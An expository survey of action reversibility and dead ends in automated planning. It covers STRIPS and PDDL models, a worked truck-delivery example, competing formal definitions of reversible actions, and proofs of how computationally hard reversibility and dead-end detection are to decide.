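# Action Reversibility and Dead Ends in Automated Planning

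## Planning tasks, undoing an action and dead ends

Automated planning is a branch of artificial intelligence in which a program takes a description of a situation, a list of available actions and a goal, and searches for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. The same program can work on parcel deliveries, satellite observations or box-pushing puzzles, as long as each problem is written as a formal model.

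In such models, the program can undo an action if some further actions lead back to exactly the situation before it. A situation is a dead end if no sequence of actions from it reaches the goal. Irreversibility and dead ends are different, but they are easy to confuse because the actions people regret most tend to be irreversible and also lead to dead ends. A small example is enough to show the difference, but it needs some vocabulary.

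### States, actions and plans

Most work on both questions uses a formalism called STRIPS, named after a now-defunct problem-solving program for a robot at the Stanford Research Institute. A robot that crosses a room changes its own position and leaves nearly everything else as it was, but an earlier system needed a special axiom for each thing that stayed put. To avoid this, Nilsson and Fikes (1970), in *STRIPS*, named only what an action changes, in an "add list" and a "delete list", and assumed that every fact on neither list stays the same. This convention is still in use.

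Faber, Morak and Chrpa (2021), in *Determining Action Reversibility in STRIPS Using Answer Set and Epistemic Logic Programming*, write the modern version in set notation. A fact is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the truck is at A". A state is the set of facts that are true at some moment, and any fact outside the set is false. An action *a* consists of three sets of facts: its preconditions pre(*a*), its add effects add(*a*) and its delete effects del(*a*). The action is applicable in a state *s* when *s* contains all of pre(*a*), and applying it produces the state

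(*s* − del(*a*)) ∪ add(*a*),

that is, the old state without the deleted facts and with the added ones.

A planning task has four parts: a set of facts, a set of actions, an initial state and a goal. The goal is a set of facts, and every state that contains all of them is a goal state, whatever other facts it contains. A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the initial state to a goal state, with each action applicable in the state where it is applied. The state space is a graph in which each state is a point and each applicable action is an arrow to the state it produces, so a plan is a path through this graph.

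Planning programs (planners, for short) usually read their tasks in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. Ghallab, Howe and colleagues (1998), in *PDDL*, introduced it for a planning competition, so that organisers could run different planners on the same problems. They meant it to express the "physics" of a domain, in the sense of what actions are possible and what they do, without any advice on how to solve a problem. A PDDL domain contains action schemas, which have parameters. Here is one for driving a truck:

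```
(:action drive
  :parameters (?from ?to)
  :precondition (and (truck-at ?from) (road ?from ?to))
  :effect (and (not (truck-at ?from)) (truck-at ?to)))
```

PDDL writes a deleted fact as a negated one instead of using a separate delete list. A separate problem definition names the objects, the initial state and the goal. Replacing the parameters with objects turns the schema drive(x,y) into ground actions such as drive(A,B). The introductory guide *Writing Planning Domains and Problems in PDDL* warns beginners that predicates have no meaning of their own. For a planner, the meaning of "road" comes only from the pairs of places listed in the initial state and how the actions use them. If the modeller forgets a road, the planner treats it as nonexistent, and any conclusion about what the truck can undo is based on that mistake.

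### A truck, a package and two one-way roads

In a small example, a one-way road leads from place A to place B and another from B to place C. A truck and a package are at A, and the goal is to have the package at C. Besides the schema for driving, there are load(x) and unload(x). Loading requires the truck and the package to be at x, adds "package in truck" and deletes "package at x". Unloading requires the truck to be at x with the package in it, and reverses those two effects. The shortest plan has four steps: load(A), drive(A,B), drive(B,C), unload(C).

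Seven facts can change in this task (three for the truck's position, three for the package's, and one for the package being in the truck), which gives 2⁷ = 128 sets of facts. Most describe impossible situations, such as the truck being in two places at once or nowhere. Twelve make physical sense, and the truck and package can reach nine of those.

| Truck | Package | Shortest way to the goal |
|---|---|---|
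| at A | at A | load, drive, drive, unload |
| at A | in the truck | drive, drive, unload |
| at B | in the truck | drive, unload |
| at B | at B | load, drive, unload |
| at C | in the truck | unload |
| at C | at C | goal already reached |
| at B | at A | dead end |
| at C | at A | dead end |
| at C | at B | dead end |

*The FF Planning System* (Hoffmann and Nebel, 2001) defines a dead end as a reachable state from which no sequence of actions achieves the goal. The states in the last three rows are dead ends because the truck has left the package behind and has no road back. If the initial state were a dead end, the task would be unsolvable.

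Undoing is a different matter. Load the package at A and unload it again, and the set of true facts is exactly what it was. Pairs of this kind are common, and *On Reasonable and Forced Goal Orderings* (2000) reports that most of the problems planning researchers use as benchmarks are invertible, a property it derives from each action having such an inverse. Driving has no inverse here, nor does any longer sequence bring the truck back, so both drive actions are irreversible in every state where they apply. (Researchers have several formal definitions of reversibility, which differ in the states they cover and in whether one sequence must serve for all of them.)

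The nine states have eleven arrows between them. Six are loadings and unloadings, all reversible. The other five are drives, and they do very different things to the goal:

- Driving from A to B with the package aboard, and then from B to C with the package aboard, brings the goal nearer.
- Driving from A to B without the package, or from B to C with the package left at B, creates a dead end.
- Driving on from B to C when the package is still at A changes nothing that matters, because the goal was already out of reach.

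So irreversibility is a poor guide to dead ends in this task. Every plan contains two irreversible drives, so a program that avoided all irreversible actions would never lose the package but could not deliver it. Labeling drive(A,B) as good or bad in every state would not help either, because the same ground action is a step of the plan in one state and leads to a dead end in another.

Daum, Torralba and colleagues point out in *Practical Undoability Checking via Contingent Planning* that only actions that cannot be undone can lead into a dead end. If the goal is reachable from a state and one applies a reversible action there, one can undo the action and then follow the original path to the goal.

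Adding a road from C to A lets the truck undo drive(A,B) by driving on to C and then to A, which takes two actions, whereas unloading took one. Undoing an action often takes a sequence of actions. In ZenoTravel, a benchmark about aeroplanes, Daum and colleagues undo a flight by refuelling, flying back and refuelling again. The extra road also makes every action in the truck task reversible and all twelve sensible states reachable. None of these states is a dead end, because the truck can always undo its actions to return to the start and then carry out the original plan.

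Whether a state is a dead end depends on the goal. In the example with two one-way roads, changing the goal to "truck at C" removes all three dead ends, since the truck can always get to C. Changing it to "package at B" gives four dead ends, including the former goal state, in which the truck and package are both at C. Neither change affects whether each drive can be undone, because the definition of undoing does not involve a goal.

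Reversibility does not guarantee that the goal can be reached, though. It only ensures that a reachable goal stays reachable. If the road from C to A is kept but the goal is for the package to be at a fourth place, D, to which no road leads, every action is reversible and yet all twelve states are dead ends.

### From wasted search to actions in the world

Planner builders were the first to worry about dead ends, because dead ends waste search. Most modern planners look for a plan by heuristic search. The planner starts at the initial state, generates the states that the applicable actions lead to, and continues from the one that looks most promising according to a heuristic, a function that estimates the distance from a state to the goal.

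Hoffmann and Nebel's planner FF outperformed every other fully automatic system at the 2000 planning competition. From its current state, FF searches for the nearest state with a lower estimated distance to the goal, commits to the path that leads there and never backtracks. Hoffmann and Nebel proved that this method always finds a plan if the task has no dead ends. If the task has them, FF may reach one and find no state with a lower estimate. It then discards its work and starts again with a more cautious search. Hoffmann and Nebel also tried restarting with random choices, but on their test tasks each attempt got stuck much as the previous one had.

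A search that can back out of a dead end loses time instead. Suppose ten deliveries like the one above run side by side, each with its own truck and roads, and the goal is to have all ten packages at C. One abandoned package makes the whole state a dead end, even if the other nine can still be delivered. The goal can be reached from only 6¹⁰ of the 9¹⁰ reachable states, or about 60 million out of 3.5 billion. More than 98 percent of the reachable states are therefore dead ends, and a program that cannot detect them may spend most of its time exploring them.

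Real benchmarks vary a good deal in this respect. *Traps, Invariants, and Dead-Ends* (Lipovetzky, Muise and Geffner, 2016) compares plain breadth-first search with and without a preprocessing step that recognises some dead ends in advance. In the Trucks domain, the step cut the number of states generated by a factor of about 100, and a stronger version cut it by about 700. These figures are weak evidence, because the plain search solved only two Trucks tasks. In three other domains the number did not change, in one of them because the step found nothing to prune.

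While a program is still planning, a dead end wastes only computing time, because the program can drop that line of search and return to an earlier state. Nilsson and Fikes distinguished the operator, which the planner applies to its model, from the routine, which makes the robot move. Search can undo any operator. But a program that starts to act before it has a complete plan, or with an incomplete model, is executing routines, and a dead end then puts the goal permanently out of reach. Faber and colleagues accordingly cite safe acting, along with early detection of dead ends, as a reason to study reversibility.

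Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo (2026), in *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions*, consider autonomous software agents that use tools, including those built on language models. Their example is an agent that shops on a user's behalf. Putting an item in the cart is easy to reverse, but placing an order may not be, since the item may ship and the user may then face an expensive return. They propose that an agent may treat an action as low-risk when it can guarantee recovery at a small cost, and otherwise ask a person before acting. They use shopping only as an illustration and ran their experiments on planning benchmarks.

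Their example illustrates irreversibility, not dead ends. If the goal is to buy the item, placing the order achieves it, so an analysis of dead ends would find no problem. The user's worry, that the money is gone and the item is the wrong one, lies outside the goal as written. Reversibility does not depend on the goal, so a test for it can flag the order, but it also flags every drive in the truck example, including the two that every delivery requires. Testing for dead ends looks too narrow to capture what people fear from such agents, and testing for irreversibility looks too broad. How far either can be adapted to this purpose is an open question, and there are several kinds of evidence on it.

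A proof about dead ends or reversibility holds for every task its definitions cover, and can establish, for instance, how much computation answering a question may require in the worst case. But it may reveal little about the tasks people actually write. Surveys of benchmarks partly fill that gap. In *Where "Ignoring Delete Lists" Works*, Hoffmann (2005) examined 30 domains, including all those of the first four international planning competitions, and proved properties of each. His results hold for every instance of those domains, however large, but they may not extend to other planning problems, because researchers chose the domains, often to test planners, rather than sampling them at random.

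Experiments, including a competition between programs, measure how often a checker or detector reaches an answer on particular tasks within a time and memory limit, and the results can change with the choice of tasks. A few cases come from working systems, such as spacecraft control and cloud administration. They are too few to show how common a problem is, but they give evidence about whether a model matched the system it described, which is assumed in proofs, surveys and benchmark experiments.

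## Definitions of a reversible action

In the truck example, undoing an action meant returning to exactly the state before it, using any number of further actions. Most papers start from this idea but differ on the details. Some call an action reversible only if a single other action can undo it. Some require one sequence of actions that works in every state, while others allow a different sequence for each state. Some also include states that the task can never reach. An action can be reversible under one definition and irreversible under another, so a list of a domain's irreversible actions means little without the definition used to produce it.

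Some notation will help. Write *a*[*s*] for the state that action *a* produces in state *s*, and π[*s*] for the state that a sequence of actions π produces there. Action *a* is undoable in *s* if some sequence π satisfies

π[*a*[*s*]] = *s*.

### One inverse action

The narrowest definition covers actions that have an inverse. It goes back to *On Reasonable and Forced Goal Orderings*, and Daum and colleagues give it as three conditions that a program can check without exploring any states. The conditions use the term "mutex": two facts are mutex if no reachable state contains both, as with "package at A" and "package in truck". An action *a* is invertible if

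1. every fact that *a* adds is mutex with one or more of its preconditions;
2. *a* deletes nothing except its own preconditions;
3. some action *b* has del(*b*) = add(*a*) and add(*b*) = del(*a*), and needs only facts that are certain to be true right after *a*, so that pre(*b*) ⊆ (pre(*a*) ∪ add(*a*)) − del(*a*).

Condition 1 guarantees that the facts *a* adds were false beforehand, so deleting them makes them false again. Condition 2 guarantees that the facts *a* deletes were true beforehand. Condition 3 guarantees that *b* is applicable immediately after *a* and reverses exactly its changes. Loading a package meets all three conditions because it adds "package in truck", which is mutex with its precondition "package at A", it deletes that precondition, and unloading reverses both effects.

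The conditions are sufficient for a one-step undo but not necessary. Suppose a modeller writes unload(A) so that it also adds "truck at A", which is already true whenever the truck unloads there. Unloading still undoes loading, but its add list no longer equals the delete list of load(A), so condition 3 fails. A negative result from this test therefore shows only that no action in the domain has a written definition that exactly reverses the original's.

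### Reverse plans

A flight in ZenoTravel, the benchmark about aeroplanes, is undoable but has no inverse. Flying back also uses fuel, so no single action restores both the plane's position and its fuel level. The sequence from the last section (refuel, fly back, refuel) restores both, and the same sequence works regardless of who is on board or where the other planes are.

Eiter, Erdem and Faber call such a fixed sequence a reverse plan. *Plan Reversals for Recovery in Execution Monitoring* describes an agent that carries out a plan and finds that something has gone wrong. In their example, a shopper takes the wrong, more expensive milk from the shelf and then cannot pay at the till. If she notices in time, she can put the milk back, take the right one and carry on with her original plan. An agent that knows which state it wants to return to can search for a way back with an ordinary planner.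 Eiter and colleagues wanted to compute reverse plans in advance and store them in a library, before the state in which the agent will act is known. Their longer treatment, *Undoing the effects of action sequences* (2007), stresses this difference from ordinary planning, in which the goal is known from the start.

Reversibility can be defined for whole sequences of actions. A sequence *R* is a reverse plan for a sequence *Q* if, for every pair of states *s* and *s*′ such that *Q* can lead from *s* to *s*′, *R* is applicable in *s*′ and always leads to *s*.

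For example, an agent in a world of blocks might be able to throw a block or carry it. A thrown block may land anywhere. Carrying a block to a named place always succeeds, wherever the block lies, so "carry block B to L" is a reverse plan for throwing B from L. An action with an unpredictable effect can therefore have a predictable reverse. Reversing a whole sequence can also take fewer actions than reversing each step. If the agent throws a block, carries it, throws it again and carries it again, one carry to its original location undoes all four actions.

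Some reverse plans work only under a condition. Suppose the agent also has a second carry action, which must specify both where the block comes from and where it goes. Then "carry B from L4 to L1" undoes a series of moves that ended with throwing B at L4, but only if B landed on L4. Eiter and colleagues call these φ-reverse plans, where φ is a formula for the condition, here "B is on L4".

### Undoing that depends on the state

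Some actions can be undone, but not by the same fixed sequence of actions in every state. In the Satellite benchmark, where satellites point instruments at targets and take images, switching an instrument off cannot always be undone by switching it on again, because switching on deletes the fact that the instrument is calibrated. To restore the calibration, the satellite has to turn to a calibration target, calibrate, and turn back to its original direction. The turning actions depend on that direction, so Daum and colleagues give an undo plan that branches on it. The right undo plan also depends on whether the instrument was calibrated before it was switched off, since calibrating a previously uncalibrated instrument would make a fact true that used to be false.

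Daum and colleagues therefore call *a* undoable if, for every reachable state *s* in which it applies, some sequence of actions leads from *a*[*s*] back to *s*. The sequence may differ from state to state. The truck example used "reversible" in this sense, and the flight and switching off the instrument both qualify.

### Getting back to something at least as good

In Movie, a small benchmark about preparing to watch a film, rewinding the film is not undoable because it adds the fact "movie rewound", which no action in the domain deletes. This doesn't prevent a planner from reaching the goal of watching the film. The only fact that rewinding deletes is that the counter stands at zero, and resetting the counter makes it true again.

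To cover such cases, Daum and colleagues define an action as rectifiable in *s* if some sequence π satisfies

π[*a*[*s*]] ⊇ *s*,

so that everything true before is true again, possibly along with other facts. Every undoable action is rectifiable, and rewinding the film shows that some rectifiable actions are not undoable.

The justification is that in STRIPS extra true facts never hurt. Preconditions and goals only list facts that must be true. If *s* ⊆ *t*, any action applicable in *s* is applicable in *t*, and

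(*s* − del(*a*)) ∪ add(*a*) ⊆ (*t* − del(*a*)) ∪ add(*a*),

so the larger state stays at least as large after each step. Any plan that works from *s* also works from *t*.

Rectifiability also has a one-step test, which Daum and colleagues take from Hoffmann's 2005 study of benchmarks. Action *a* is at-least-invertible if some action *b* is always applicable after it, adds at least everything *a* deleted, and deletes only facts that are mutex with some precondition of *a* and were therefore false before *a*. Resetting the counter has no preconditions and deletes nothing, so it serves as *b* for rewinding.

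The definition suits planners better than people because it treats every additional true fact as harmless, and whether a fact is additional depends on how the modeller phrased it. If breaking a vase adds "vase broken" and deletes nothing, breaking it is rectifiable without any further action. If breaking it instead deletes "vase intact" and nothing restores that fact, it is not rectifiable.

### Which states count

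Daum and colleagues also define a stricter property. An action is universally undoable if one can undo it in every state that contains its preconditions, including states the task never reaches. In Barman, a benchmark about a robot that mixes drinks, the action "leave" puts a container down on the table. It is undoable but not universally undoable. The action "grasp" picks the container up again, which undoes leave in every reachable state. But in some unreachable states, the robot holds a container that also stands on the table. After leave and grasp in such a state, the robot holds the container but it no longer stands on the table, so the original state is not restored.

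The same thing happens with the truck. If the package is both at A and in the truck, which is impossible, loading it leaves only one fact about its position. Load and unload each remove one such fact for every one they add, so no sequence of them produces two again. Loading is therefore not universally undoable, even though it is invertible, the narrowest property of all, because the mutex in condition 1 need not hold in unreachable states. Daum and colleagues cite the ZenoTravel flight as universally undoable, but that seems to be true only if one leaves out states in which the plane is in two cities at once, since the return flight would delete one of the two locations.

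Impossible states are worth considering because finding out which states a task can reach is itself hard, and because a universal result carries over to every task with the same actions, whatever its initial state and goal. A practical compromise is to rule out some impossible states with invariants, which are formulas known to hold in every reachable state, such as "no container is both held and on the table". An invariant of this kind is also necessary in the Satellite domain. Without the information that a satellite always points somewhere, the undo plan for switching off an instrument must also work when the satellite points nowhere, and recalibration is then impossible.

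Whether an action is universally reversible also depends on how the modeller represents states. *Universal and Uniform Action Reversibility* uses a format in which a state gives each of several variables exactly one value. In the truck task, one variable holds the truck's position (A, B or C) and another the package's (A, B, C or in the truck). That gives 3 × 4 = 12 states, which are exactly the twelve sensible ones among the 128 sets of facts. This format cannot express a package in two places, so loading becomes universally reversible. If two papers disagree about whether an action is universally reversible, the cause may be a difference in format rather than a mistake.

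### A general framework

Morak, Chrpa and colleagues (2020), in *On the Reversibility of Actions in Planning*, proposed a notion broad enough to include the earlier ones. They let the set of states vary. Given a set *S*, action *a* is *S*-reversible if

for every *s* in *S* where *a* applies, there is a π such that π[*a*[*s*]] = *s*.

It is uniformly *S*-reversible if

there is a π such that, for every *s* in *S* where *a* applies, π[*a*[*s*]] = *s*.

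The two lines differ only in the order of "for every *s*" and "there is a π". The first allows a different sequence π for each state *s*, while the second requires a single sequence that works for every *s*.

An example from Daum and colleagues shows that an action can be reversible in every state where it applies without being uniformly reversible. There are two facts, *p* and *q*. Action *a* needs *p* and deletes it, action *b* adds both *p* and *q*, and action *c* adds *p* and deletes *q*. After *a*, *b* restores the old state if *q* was true, and *c* restores it if *q* was false. No single plan works in both cases, because any reverse plan must contain *b* or *c* to restore *p*, and the last of them to occur fixes the value of *q*, whatever it was before.

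Older definitions correspond to particular choices of *S*. If *S* is the set of reachable states, an *S*-reversible action is undoable in Daum and colleagues' sense. If *S* is the set of all states, the action is universally reversible. It is often easier to describe *S* with a formula φ than with a list, and a φ-reversible action is one that is reversible in every state where φ is true. Chrpa and colleagues note that Eiter, Erdem and Faber's reverse plans correspond to the uniform case.

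An action that is reversible over *S* is reversible over every subset of *S*. An action that is reversible over *S*₁ and over *S*₂ is also reversible over their union, but an action that is uniformly reversible over each set may not be uniformly reversible over the union, as the example with *p* and *q* shows. Uniform reverse plans still often suffice if one divides the states into groups, finds one reverse plan per group, and checks that the groups cover every state in which the action applies.

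Chrpa and colleagues also considered actions that change only variables mentioned in their own preconditions. They proved that, if every variable in the domain has at least two possible values, such an action is universally uniformly reversible exactly when it has a reverse plan that involves only those variables. If a reverse plan needed another variable to have a particular value, or set it to one, the plan would fail in states where that variable started with a different value. With the extra road from C to A, driving from B to C and then to A undoes drive(A,B) wherever the package is, because the route involves only the truck's position.

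Now suppose that a drive requires its destination to be free, and that it makes the destination occupied and the origin free. The way back goes through C, which must be free, so drive(A,B) is no longer universally uniformly reversible. But it is uniformly φ-reversible, where φ adds "C is free" and "A is occupied" to the action's preconditions. This is more informative than a negative result alone, because an agent could check φ before driving.

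An action is *S*-irreversible if no sequence undoes it in any state of *S* where it applies. This is much stronger than not being reversible. If action *c* is removed from the earlier example with *p* and *q*, *a* can be undone when *q* was true but not when *q* was false, so *a* is neither universally reversible nor universally irreversible. Many actions are probably neither, and a checker that reports only "reversible" or "irreversible" will not identify them.

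### Actions with several outcomes

So far every action except throwing a block has had a single known result. In FOND planning, the state is fully observable, but an action may have any of several outcomes, and so may the actions meant to undo it. A fixed sequence of actions cannot adapt to these outcomes, so the usual solution is a policy, which assigns actions to states and stops at a state with no assigned action.

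*Weak and Strong Reversibility of Non-deterministic Actions* (Med, Chrpa and colleagues, 2024) extends the framework to actions with several possible outcomes. An action *a* that is applicable in a state *s* is weakly reversible there if some policy has a chance of stopping in *s* from every outcome of *a*. It is strongly reversible if some policy, started from any outcome of *a*, can stop only in *s* and never enters a state from which it can no longer reach *s*. Strong reversibility assumes fairness, meaning that every outcome of an action has a nonzero chance each time the action is applied, so a policy may keep retrying a step until it works.

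Their example has a door and a window. The action "vent" applies when the window is closed, and it opens both the door and the window. Closing the door sometimes fails and leaves it open. Closing the window sometimes breaks it, and no action repairs a broken window.

- If the door was closed before venting, the policy that closes the door and then the window may restore the old state, and if the door was open, closing the window alone may do so. Venting is therefore weakly reversible in every state where it applies.
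- It is not strongly reversible in any of them, because the window may break.

In a variant of the example, only a draught breaks the window, so closing the window is safe when the door is shut. If the door was closed before venting, one can now keep trying to shut the door until it closes and then close the window without risk, so venting is strongly reversible in that state. If the door was open before venting, the only way back to the old state is to close the window in the draught, so venting is still only weakly reversible there.

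An action can be weakly reversible even if there is no reliable way to undo it. Med and colleagues describe a bowling alley where one action sets all the pins upright and another rolls a ball, which may knock over any of the standing pins, or none. Resetting the pins is weakly reversible because a roll might leave them exactly as they were before the reset.

Tossing a coin is reversible but not uniformly reversible. The coin shows heads or tails and can be tossed at any time. If it showed heads before the toss, the policy "toss while it shows tails" eventually restores heads, and the corresponding policy restores tails. Tossing is therefore strongly reversible in every state. However, no single policy undoes it in both states, because such a policy would have to stop at both heads and tails and so could never toss the coin. In general, a uniform reverse policy cannot assign an action to any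 state of *S* in which the original action applies, because it has to stop there.

Uniformity is also a looser requirement for policies than for sequences, since a policy can choose actions based on the current state. In the example with *p* and *q*, the policy "apply *b* if *q* is true and *c* if *q* is false, as long as *p* is false" undoes *a* from both states, although no single sequence does. In a similar case from Med and colleagues, an agent moves from A to B, and one policy can bring it back whether a further variable allows a direct return or requires going through C.

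Med and colleagues explain irreversibility informally as having no way to undo any of an action's effects. Under their formal definition, however, an action is irreversible in *s* if no policy has a chance of returning to *s* from every outcome, so one outcome with no chance of return is enough. The two differ on the example of closing the window. If the window closes as intended, one can get back to the earlier state by venting (and closing the door again if necessary), but if it breaks, the damage is permanent. The action is therefore irreversible under the formal definition, which matches what Med and colleagues say of the example, but not under the informal explanation. The formal definition is more useful to someone worried about accidents, because it flags actions that are usually harmless but occasionally do permanent damage.

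### Action schemas

All these definitions concern ground actions, such as drive(A,B). A domain with many objects can have an enormous number of them, so it would be convenient to check the schema drive(x,y) once for all objects. *On Action Reversibility in Lifted Planning* (Morak, Chrpa and colleagues, July 2026) defines reversibility for schemas. A schema is φ-reversible if, for every finite set of objects and every state over those objects in which φ is true, each ground action made from the schema is reversible in that state. The formula φ may now use variables and quantifiers, for example "no package is in two places".

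Uniform reversibility is harder to carry over to schemas. Requiring only that the same sequence of schemas always undoes the action is not enough, because that sequence can stand for different trips in different states. Suppose two routes lead from B back to A, one through C and one through D, and roadworks close one or the other depending on the state. The sequence "drive, drive" undoes drive(A,B) in either case, but it does not specify which route to take. Morak and colleagues therefore fix how the variables of the reversing schemas relate to those of the original one. For example, loading package *p* into truck *t* at location *l* pairs with unloading the same *p* from the same *t* at the same *l*. Reversing schemas may also mention other objects, but one has to choose these for each ground action before knowing the state, so returning through C in one state and D in another does not make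 drive(A,B) uniformly reversible.

In each state where φ holds, the printed definition requires the chosen sequence to reverse the ground action only if that action is reversible at all. A schema that can never be reversed therefore satisfies the definition trivially. The definition is presumably meant to require an actual reverse plan, because the paper's theorems equate universal uniform reversibility of a schema with that of its ground actions, which does require one.

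One of those theorems makes schemas much easier to handle. To find out whether a schema is universally uniformly reversible, it is enough to check a single ground action made by replacing its variables with distinct objects. If that one passes, all the others pass too, however many packages or trucks a task contains. (For arbitrary formulas φ, by contrast, no algorithm can decide the question in general.)

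However, this class is small in plain STRIPS. It does not include loading a package, because loading cannot be reversed from a state in which the package is already in the truck and also at the location. With a formula φ that excludes such states, loading is uniformly φ-reversible by unloading the package.

### From undoable actions to tasks without dead ends

An undoable action never turns a state from which the goal is reachable into a dead end. A task is reversible if, from every reachable state, some sequence of actions leads back to the initial state. Daum and colleagues proved that a task is reversible exactly when all its actions are undoable.

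Suppose first that the task is reversible and that action *a* applies in a reachable state *s*. The state *a*[*s*] is also reachable, so some sequence of actions leads from it back to the initial state. Applying that sequence, and then the actions that originally led from the initial state to *s*, undoes *a*.

If every action is undoable and some sequence *a*₁, …, *a*ₙ leads from the initial state to *s*, then undoing the actions in reverse order, from *a*ₙ to *a*₁, leads from *s* back to the initial state. This works because each undoing ends in the state where the next one must start.

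A solvable task whose actions are all undoable therefore has no dead ends, because from any reachable state one can return to the initial state and carry out a plan from there. The truck task with the unreachable fourth place D showed why the task must be solvable.

A solvable task has no reachable dead ends if every action is rectifiable, even if some actions are not undoable, although the path back may then never pass through the initial state again. Suppose a plan π reaches the goal from *s*, and action *a* is applied in *s*. Rectifying *a* leads to a state that contains all of *s*, so π also works from there, and the goal stays reachable after each action. A task that includes rewinding the film can meet this condition, but not the stricter condition that every action be undoable.

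The converse fails for both properties. In the truck task with two one-way roads, changing the goal to "truck at C" leaves no dead ends, although no drive is undoable or rectifiable. A single irreversible action therefore means the proof no longer applies, but whether that action creates a dead end depends on the goal. The result is most useful when a checker can show that all actions are undoable or rectifiable. If it finds one that is neither, the task may or may not have dead ends. Universally undoable actions are also undoable in reachable states, so a checker can test for the universal property and still apply the result to the task.

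Med and colleagues write that applying a reversible action does not lead to a dead end unless the agent was already in one. When actions can have several outcomes, whether this is true depends on the definition of a dead end. For strongly reversible actions, it is true even if a dead end is a state from which no policy guarantees the goal under the fairness assumption, because the agent can return to the earlier state for certain and continue with the policy that worked there. For weakly reversible actions, it is true only if a dead end is a state from which the goal cannot be reached even with lucky outcomes. Suppose the goal is to have the window closed and a job done that does not affect the door or the window. Before venting, the agent can guarantee both. Afterwards, it can still achieve both if the window does not break, but it can no longer guarantee them.

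## Proofs of how hard reversibility and dead ends are to decide

Under any definition of reversibility, a program cannot check it simply by looking at every state, because there can be too many. Ten copies of the truck task take only ten times as much text to describe as one, but they have about 3.5 billion reachable states instead of nine. Researchers have therefore asked how much time or memory a checker needs in the worst case. For most versions of the question, a checker needs at least as much as planning does, but one restricted version has a test that often takes very little computation.

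### Complexity classes

Complexity theory sorts yes-or-no questions by how much time or memory algorithms need to answer them as the input grows. Here the input is the written description of the domain or task, not its state space. An amount of time or memory is polynomial if it grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length n, such as n². Exponential growth, such as 2ⁿ, eventually exceeds any fixed power of n.

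- **NP** contains the questions for which every "yes" has a short proof that a program can check in polynomial time. "Does this task have a plan no longer than its own description?" is one, since the plan is the proof. In **co-NP**, every "no" has such a proof.
- **The second level of the polynomial hierarchy** contains questions with two choices in a row. Some ask whether every short *x* has a short *y* that fits it (the class Π₂ᵖ). Others ask whether a single short *x* fits every short *y* (Σ₂ᵖ).
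- **PSPACE** contains the questions that an algorithm can answer with polynomial memory, however long it takes.
- **EXPTIME** and **EXPSPACE** allow exponential time and exponential memory. **NEXPTIME**, which lies between them, only requires that a program can check a proof of "yes" in exponential time.
- A question is **undecidable** if no algorithm answers it correctly for every input, even with unlimited time and memory.

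A problem is hard for a complexity class if every problem in the class can be translated into it in polynomial time, and complete if it also belongs to the class. EXPTIME-complete problems provably have no polynomial-time algorithms. Almost all specialists believe the same is true of PSPACE-complete problems, but nobody has proved it.

Tom Bylander proved in 1994 that deciding whether a STRIPS task has a plan is PSPACE-complete. A 30-digit binary counter illustrates why time is a bigger problem than memory. The counter can only count up, and it returns to zero after its highest value. It can be described with 31 actions, one for each digit that can turn from 0 to 1 and one for the return to zero. Every action is reversible, but undoing a single step takes 2³⁰ − 1 further steps, which is more than a billion. A program can follow all of these steps with memory for 30 digits.

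Most of the results for ground actions come from Morak and colleagues (2020). *Non-deterministic Action Reversibility* (Med, Morak and colleagues, 2025) summarises several of them and adds results for actions with more than one possible outcome.

| Question | Complexity | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Is a ground action φ-reversible? | PSPACE-complete | 2020 paper, as Med and colleagues report |
| The same, with reverse plans of polynomial length | Π₂ᵖ-complete | construction below |
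| Is it uniformly φ-reversible? | PSPACE-hard | 2020 paper, as Med and colleagues report |
| The same, with a reverse plan of polynomial length | harder than NP, seemingly not Σ₂ᵖ-hard | 2020 paper, as Med and colleagues report |
| Is it universally uniformly reversible? | PSPACE-complete; NP-complete with polynomial length | Morak and colleagues, 2026 |
| Is an action with several outcomes weakly reversible? | PSPACE-complete | Med and colleagues |
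| Is it strongly reversible? | EXPTIME-complete | Med and colleagues |
| Is it strongly uniformly reversible? | EXPTIME-hard, in NEXPTIME | Med and colleagues |
| Is an action schema φ-reversible, for any first-order φ? | undecidable | Morak and colleagues, 2026 |
| The same, for a fixed set of objects | EXPSPACE-complete | Morak and colleagues, 2026 |
| Is a schema universally uniformly reversible? | in PSPACE; in NP with polynomial length | Morak and colleagues, 2026 |
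| Is a task free of dead ends? | PSPACE-complete | Hoffmann and Nebel |

### Why undoing an action is as hard as planning

The hardness proof turns any planning task into a question about undoing one action. It gives every variable an extra value, "undefined", and adds two actions. The action *start* applies only when all variables are undefined and sets them to their values in the initial state. The action *end* applies in any goal state and makes all variables undefined again.

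In the truck task, *start* puts the truck and the package at A, and *end* requires the package to be at C. To undo *start*, one has to load the package, drive to B and then C, unload, and apply *end*. Only *end* produces undefined values, so *start* can be undone only by reaching the goal. If the goal is instead to have the package at D, the place without a road, *start* is irreversible. A program that could decide reversibility quickly could therefore also quickly decide whether any given task has a plan. Because *start* applies in only one state, universal, uniform and ordinary reversibility are equivalent for it, and the proof covers all three.

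Deciding reversibility also takes at most polynomially more memory than planning. An algorithm can check, for each state *s* in which φ holds and the action *a* applies, whether a plan leads from *a*[*s*] back to *s*. There may be exponentially many such states, but the algorithm can check them one at a time and reuse the same memory.

### Short reverse plans

A reverse plan with a billion steps has little practical value, so in 2020 Morak and colleagues also considered reverse plans of polynomial length. They showed that checking reversibility with reverse plans this short is harder than finding an ordinary plan of polynomial length, which is NP-complete.

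Reversibility is hard to decide because a checker has to deal with many starting states. If the reverse plan may depend on the state, the question becomes "does every state have a short reverse plan?", which places it in Π₂ᵖ. It is also as hard as any question in that class. The proof encodes the problem of deciding whether, for every setting of some true/false variables *X*, there is a setting of other variables *Y* that makes a given formula true. The state records *X*, and the action deletes a fact *p*. To restore *p*, the agent must choose a setting of *Y*, check that each part of the formula is true, and then erase its choices. If φ describes the states that record a setting of *X* and in which the agent has not yet chosen anything, the action is φ-reversible exactly when every setting of *X* has a suitable setting of *Y*.

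Reversibility is easier to decide when the same reverse plan must work in every state, though the action is then harder to reverse. Med and colleagues report that the 2020 paper proved this uniform version hard for UNIQUESAT (deciding whether a formula has exactly one solution), but that it does not seem to be hard for Σ₂ᵖ. A likely explanation is that a fixed sequence of STRIPS actions leaves each fact it adds or deletes with the same value, whatever the starting state. The sequence can therefore restore the original state only if φ and the action's preconditions already fix that value. A checker can identify the fixed facts with one or two NP or co-NP queries per fact, then search for a short reverse plan that uses only those facts. The same argument shows that the uniform question without a length limit is in PSPACE, whereas the 2020 paper gave no upper bound for that question.

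If φ places no restriction on the state, only the action's own preconditions fix any facts, and a checker can read them off directly.

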